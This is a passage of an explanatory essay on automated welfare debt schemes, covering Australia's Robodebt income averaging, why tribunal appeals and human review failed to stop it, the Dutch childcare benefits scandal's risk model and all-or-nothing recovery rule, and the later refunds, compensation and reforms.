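The letters told people to go online and explain the difference between the two income figures. Anyone who did not could receive a debt based on averaging. Some debts went back about five years, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Many former claimants never saw the letter because they had moved. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letter to force people to respond online.

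Responding did not always protect people either. People who correctly confirmed their employer's figure for the year were not warned that the program would then average it. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum. The department could take the money from a person's benefits or tax refund, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

Robodebt therefore had nearly every obstacle in the appeal example. The department could have foreseen the result, because only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 trials. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concluded from this evidence that 60% of the planned reviews would produce probably inaccurate debts. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had received debts based on averaging.

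### Winning a case without changing the rule

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which mostly agreed with them. In 431 cases, it was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. It accepted averaging in another 114. People therefore won about 79% of these disputes, close to the 80% in the example. But the government eventually refunded about 381,000 people, roughly 880 for each of the 431 cases.

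The rulings had little effect because the department applied each one only to the person who had won it. It obtained other evidence about that person's income, as the tribunal had ordered, and continued to use averaging for everyone else. The law required it to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. If it disagreed with them, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the dispute public. The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so other claimants could not cite them.

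The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person a year, although the staff had other work. Software could now find every ruling on a disputed method within hours. This would help a department that missed important rulings by accident, but not one that chose to disregard them. In a 2018 draft, outside solicitors advised the department responsible for social security law that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

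Other forms of scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) adds that the department responded to individual complaints by defending the scheme instead of learning from them.

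In 2019 two people took their cases to the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised the department that averaging could not establish the first person's debt, so the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case. An agency can keep an unlawful rule going for years by conceding the cases most likely to overturn it. But the department also had to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on them in November 2019 and settled the second case, in which the court declared that averages were not enough to prove the debt.

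By then the delay had affected most of the people involved. According to the phase-by-phase figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), about 929,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after early 2017, by which time the first tribunal rulings and a wave of press reports had already exposed the problem.

### Could a better model or a reviewer have prevented Robodebt?

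A better model could not have fixed the calculation. Suppose a second person also earned A$26,000 in the year, but earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. This person and the woman who lost her job have the same yearly total, so the total doesn't show which of them owes money. A model with more data might estimate that one of them has a 70% chance of owing something, but the law required the department to establish actual income, which a probability doesn't provide.

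The estimate could still have been useful in the old process, where a discrepancy only led an officer to open a file. But the gains might have been small, because officers already checked the files with the largest discrepancies, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The officers whom Robodebt replaced could have filled that role because they could obtain payslips and drop a case, but not just any reviewer would have been enough. When staff processed cases by hand in a 2015 version of the scheme, they still relied on the employer's figure if a person did not respond. A long-serving employee later said that the department did not let staff check the automated results against evidence that people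 had already provided.

A reviewer following those instructions would have seen the same A$26,000, done the same division and approved the debt. Preventing the harm required staff who could look for other evidence and a rule against raising a debt without it. The department would then have needed many more officers or had to pursue far fewer people. Either would have undermined the savings it had promised the government, which depended on taking staff out of the process.

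### All or nothing in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax office pays working parents much of the cost of childcare in advance. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand without knowing why they scored high. Other families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency.

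The Dutch tax office could treat parents as fraudsters for filling in a form wrongly or paying too little of their own share of childcare costs, NL Times (2020) reported in its coverage of the first parliamentary inquiry. The office stopped their benefits without giving reasons and demanded past payments back. Officials also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. They singled out some 11,000 families with dual nationality, Dutch News (2021) reported in its coverage of the debate after the scandal brought down the government.

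The demands were so large because the tax office read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 80%. The parents receive €8,000 and should pay the other €2,000, but can prove they paid only €1,800. If the benefit covered 80% of the €9,800 they can account for, they would be entitled to €7,840 and owe €160. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they owed €8,000, 50 times as much.

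The administrative courts accepted this reading for years. The Council of State's judicial division, the highest court for these cases, abandoned it only in October 2019. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that the administrative courts had known about the devastating effects and failed to protect people.

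The Dutch judges were independent of the tax office but made the same error on this point, so they added no more protection than a reviewer who copies the machine's output. In the appeals example, the success rate for parents with a small shortfall would fall from 80% to nearly zero. They could all have appealed with good lawyers and complete files and still lost. The Australian tribunal mostly got the law right but could not make the department change its rule. The Dutch courts could have changed the rule much earlier, because the tax office relied on their approval.

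### What would have helped the Dutch families

Removing nationality from the risk model would have stopped one form of discrimination in choosing whom to check, but making the model more accurate could have increased the harm. Suppose staff check 1,000 families. The old model leads them to 200 that have made small mistakes, and a more accurate one leads them to 400. Every finding is correct, but the number of families who have to repay everything doubles.

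Staff already reviewed the families that the model flagged, so human review would not have been new. The inquiry recommended a right to personal contact with the government. A more careful official might have phoned to ask for a missing receipt and cleared parents who had paid in full. But parents who really were €200 short needed an official with the power to reduce the demand, or a court that required a reduction.

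Officials with that power might not have used it. The inquiry found that agencies counted recovered benefits as income in their business cases, which gave them a reason to look for fraud even where none existed. Budget cuts and digitisation had also left people with less help in completing forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). With someone to answer their questions, people might have avoided some of the mistakes that the tax office punished.

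### Repairing the harm

Refunds cannot repair all the harm a false debt causes. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000 after they fell behind on repayments. Authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, although this figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) gives a lower count of over 1,600. Of the 722 families that had asked for help by early 2024, only 23 had their children back home.

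Compensation schemes also have to choose between the risk of paying people who were not victims and the risk of refusing people who were. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (June 2026) relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. At €30,000 each, those payments would come to €600 million.

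Stricter checks would have saved some of that money but made genuine victims wait. If 50,000 people applied and 100 assessors each completed two careful assessments a week, the last applicant would wait almost five years for an answer. A government that has treated small mistakes as fraud may reasonably prefer to pay some people too readily. It could also pay everyone a smaller sum quickly and reserve careful assessment for larger claims.

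As a first step, the Australian government decided in 2020 to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, without requiring people to prove anything individually. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. The tribunal's rulings could have started this kind of general correction three years earlier.

Compensation for the harm took longer. A class action led to a settlement of A$112 million, which did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another settlement, worth A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). It includes A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. About three times as many people received refunds as registered. Some of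 the others may not have been eligible, but requiring people to register can exclude the same people who never opened the first letter.

The robodebt compensation payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September, Parliament passed a law exempting them from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without the exemption, compensation for unlawful debts could have reduced some people's current benefits.

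The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended reforms that address several of the obstacles to appeal. It said agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and let independent experts examine the rules. It also said the benefits agency should not collect a disputed debt while it is under review unless a law expressly allows it. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings with wider implications, and that officials tell senior staff about them. It also proposed a legal duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

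The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and has since replaced the tribunal. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission said the changes to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman were in place. It had found two officials corrupt but did not refer them to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

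There was still no general law on automated decisions that month, when Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, called for one in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). In October the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation because Centrelink, its benefits service, had unlawfully suspended their payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). Once again, people have to see the invitation and respond before they can get any money.
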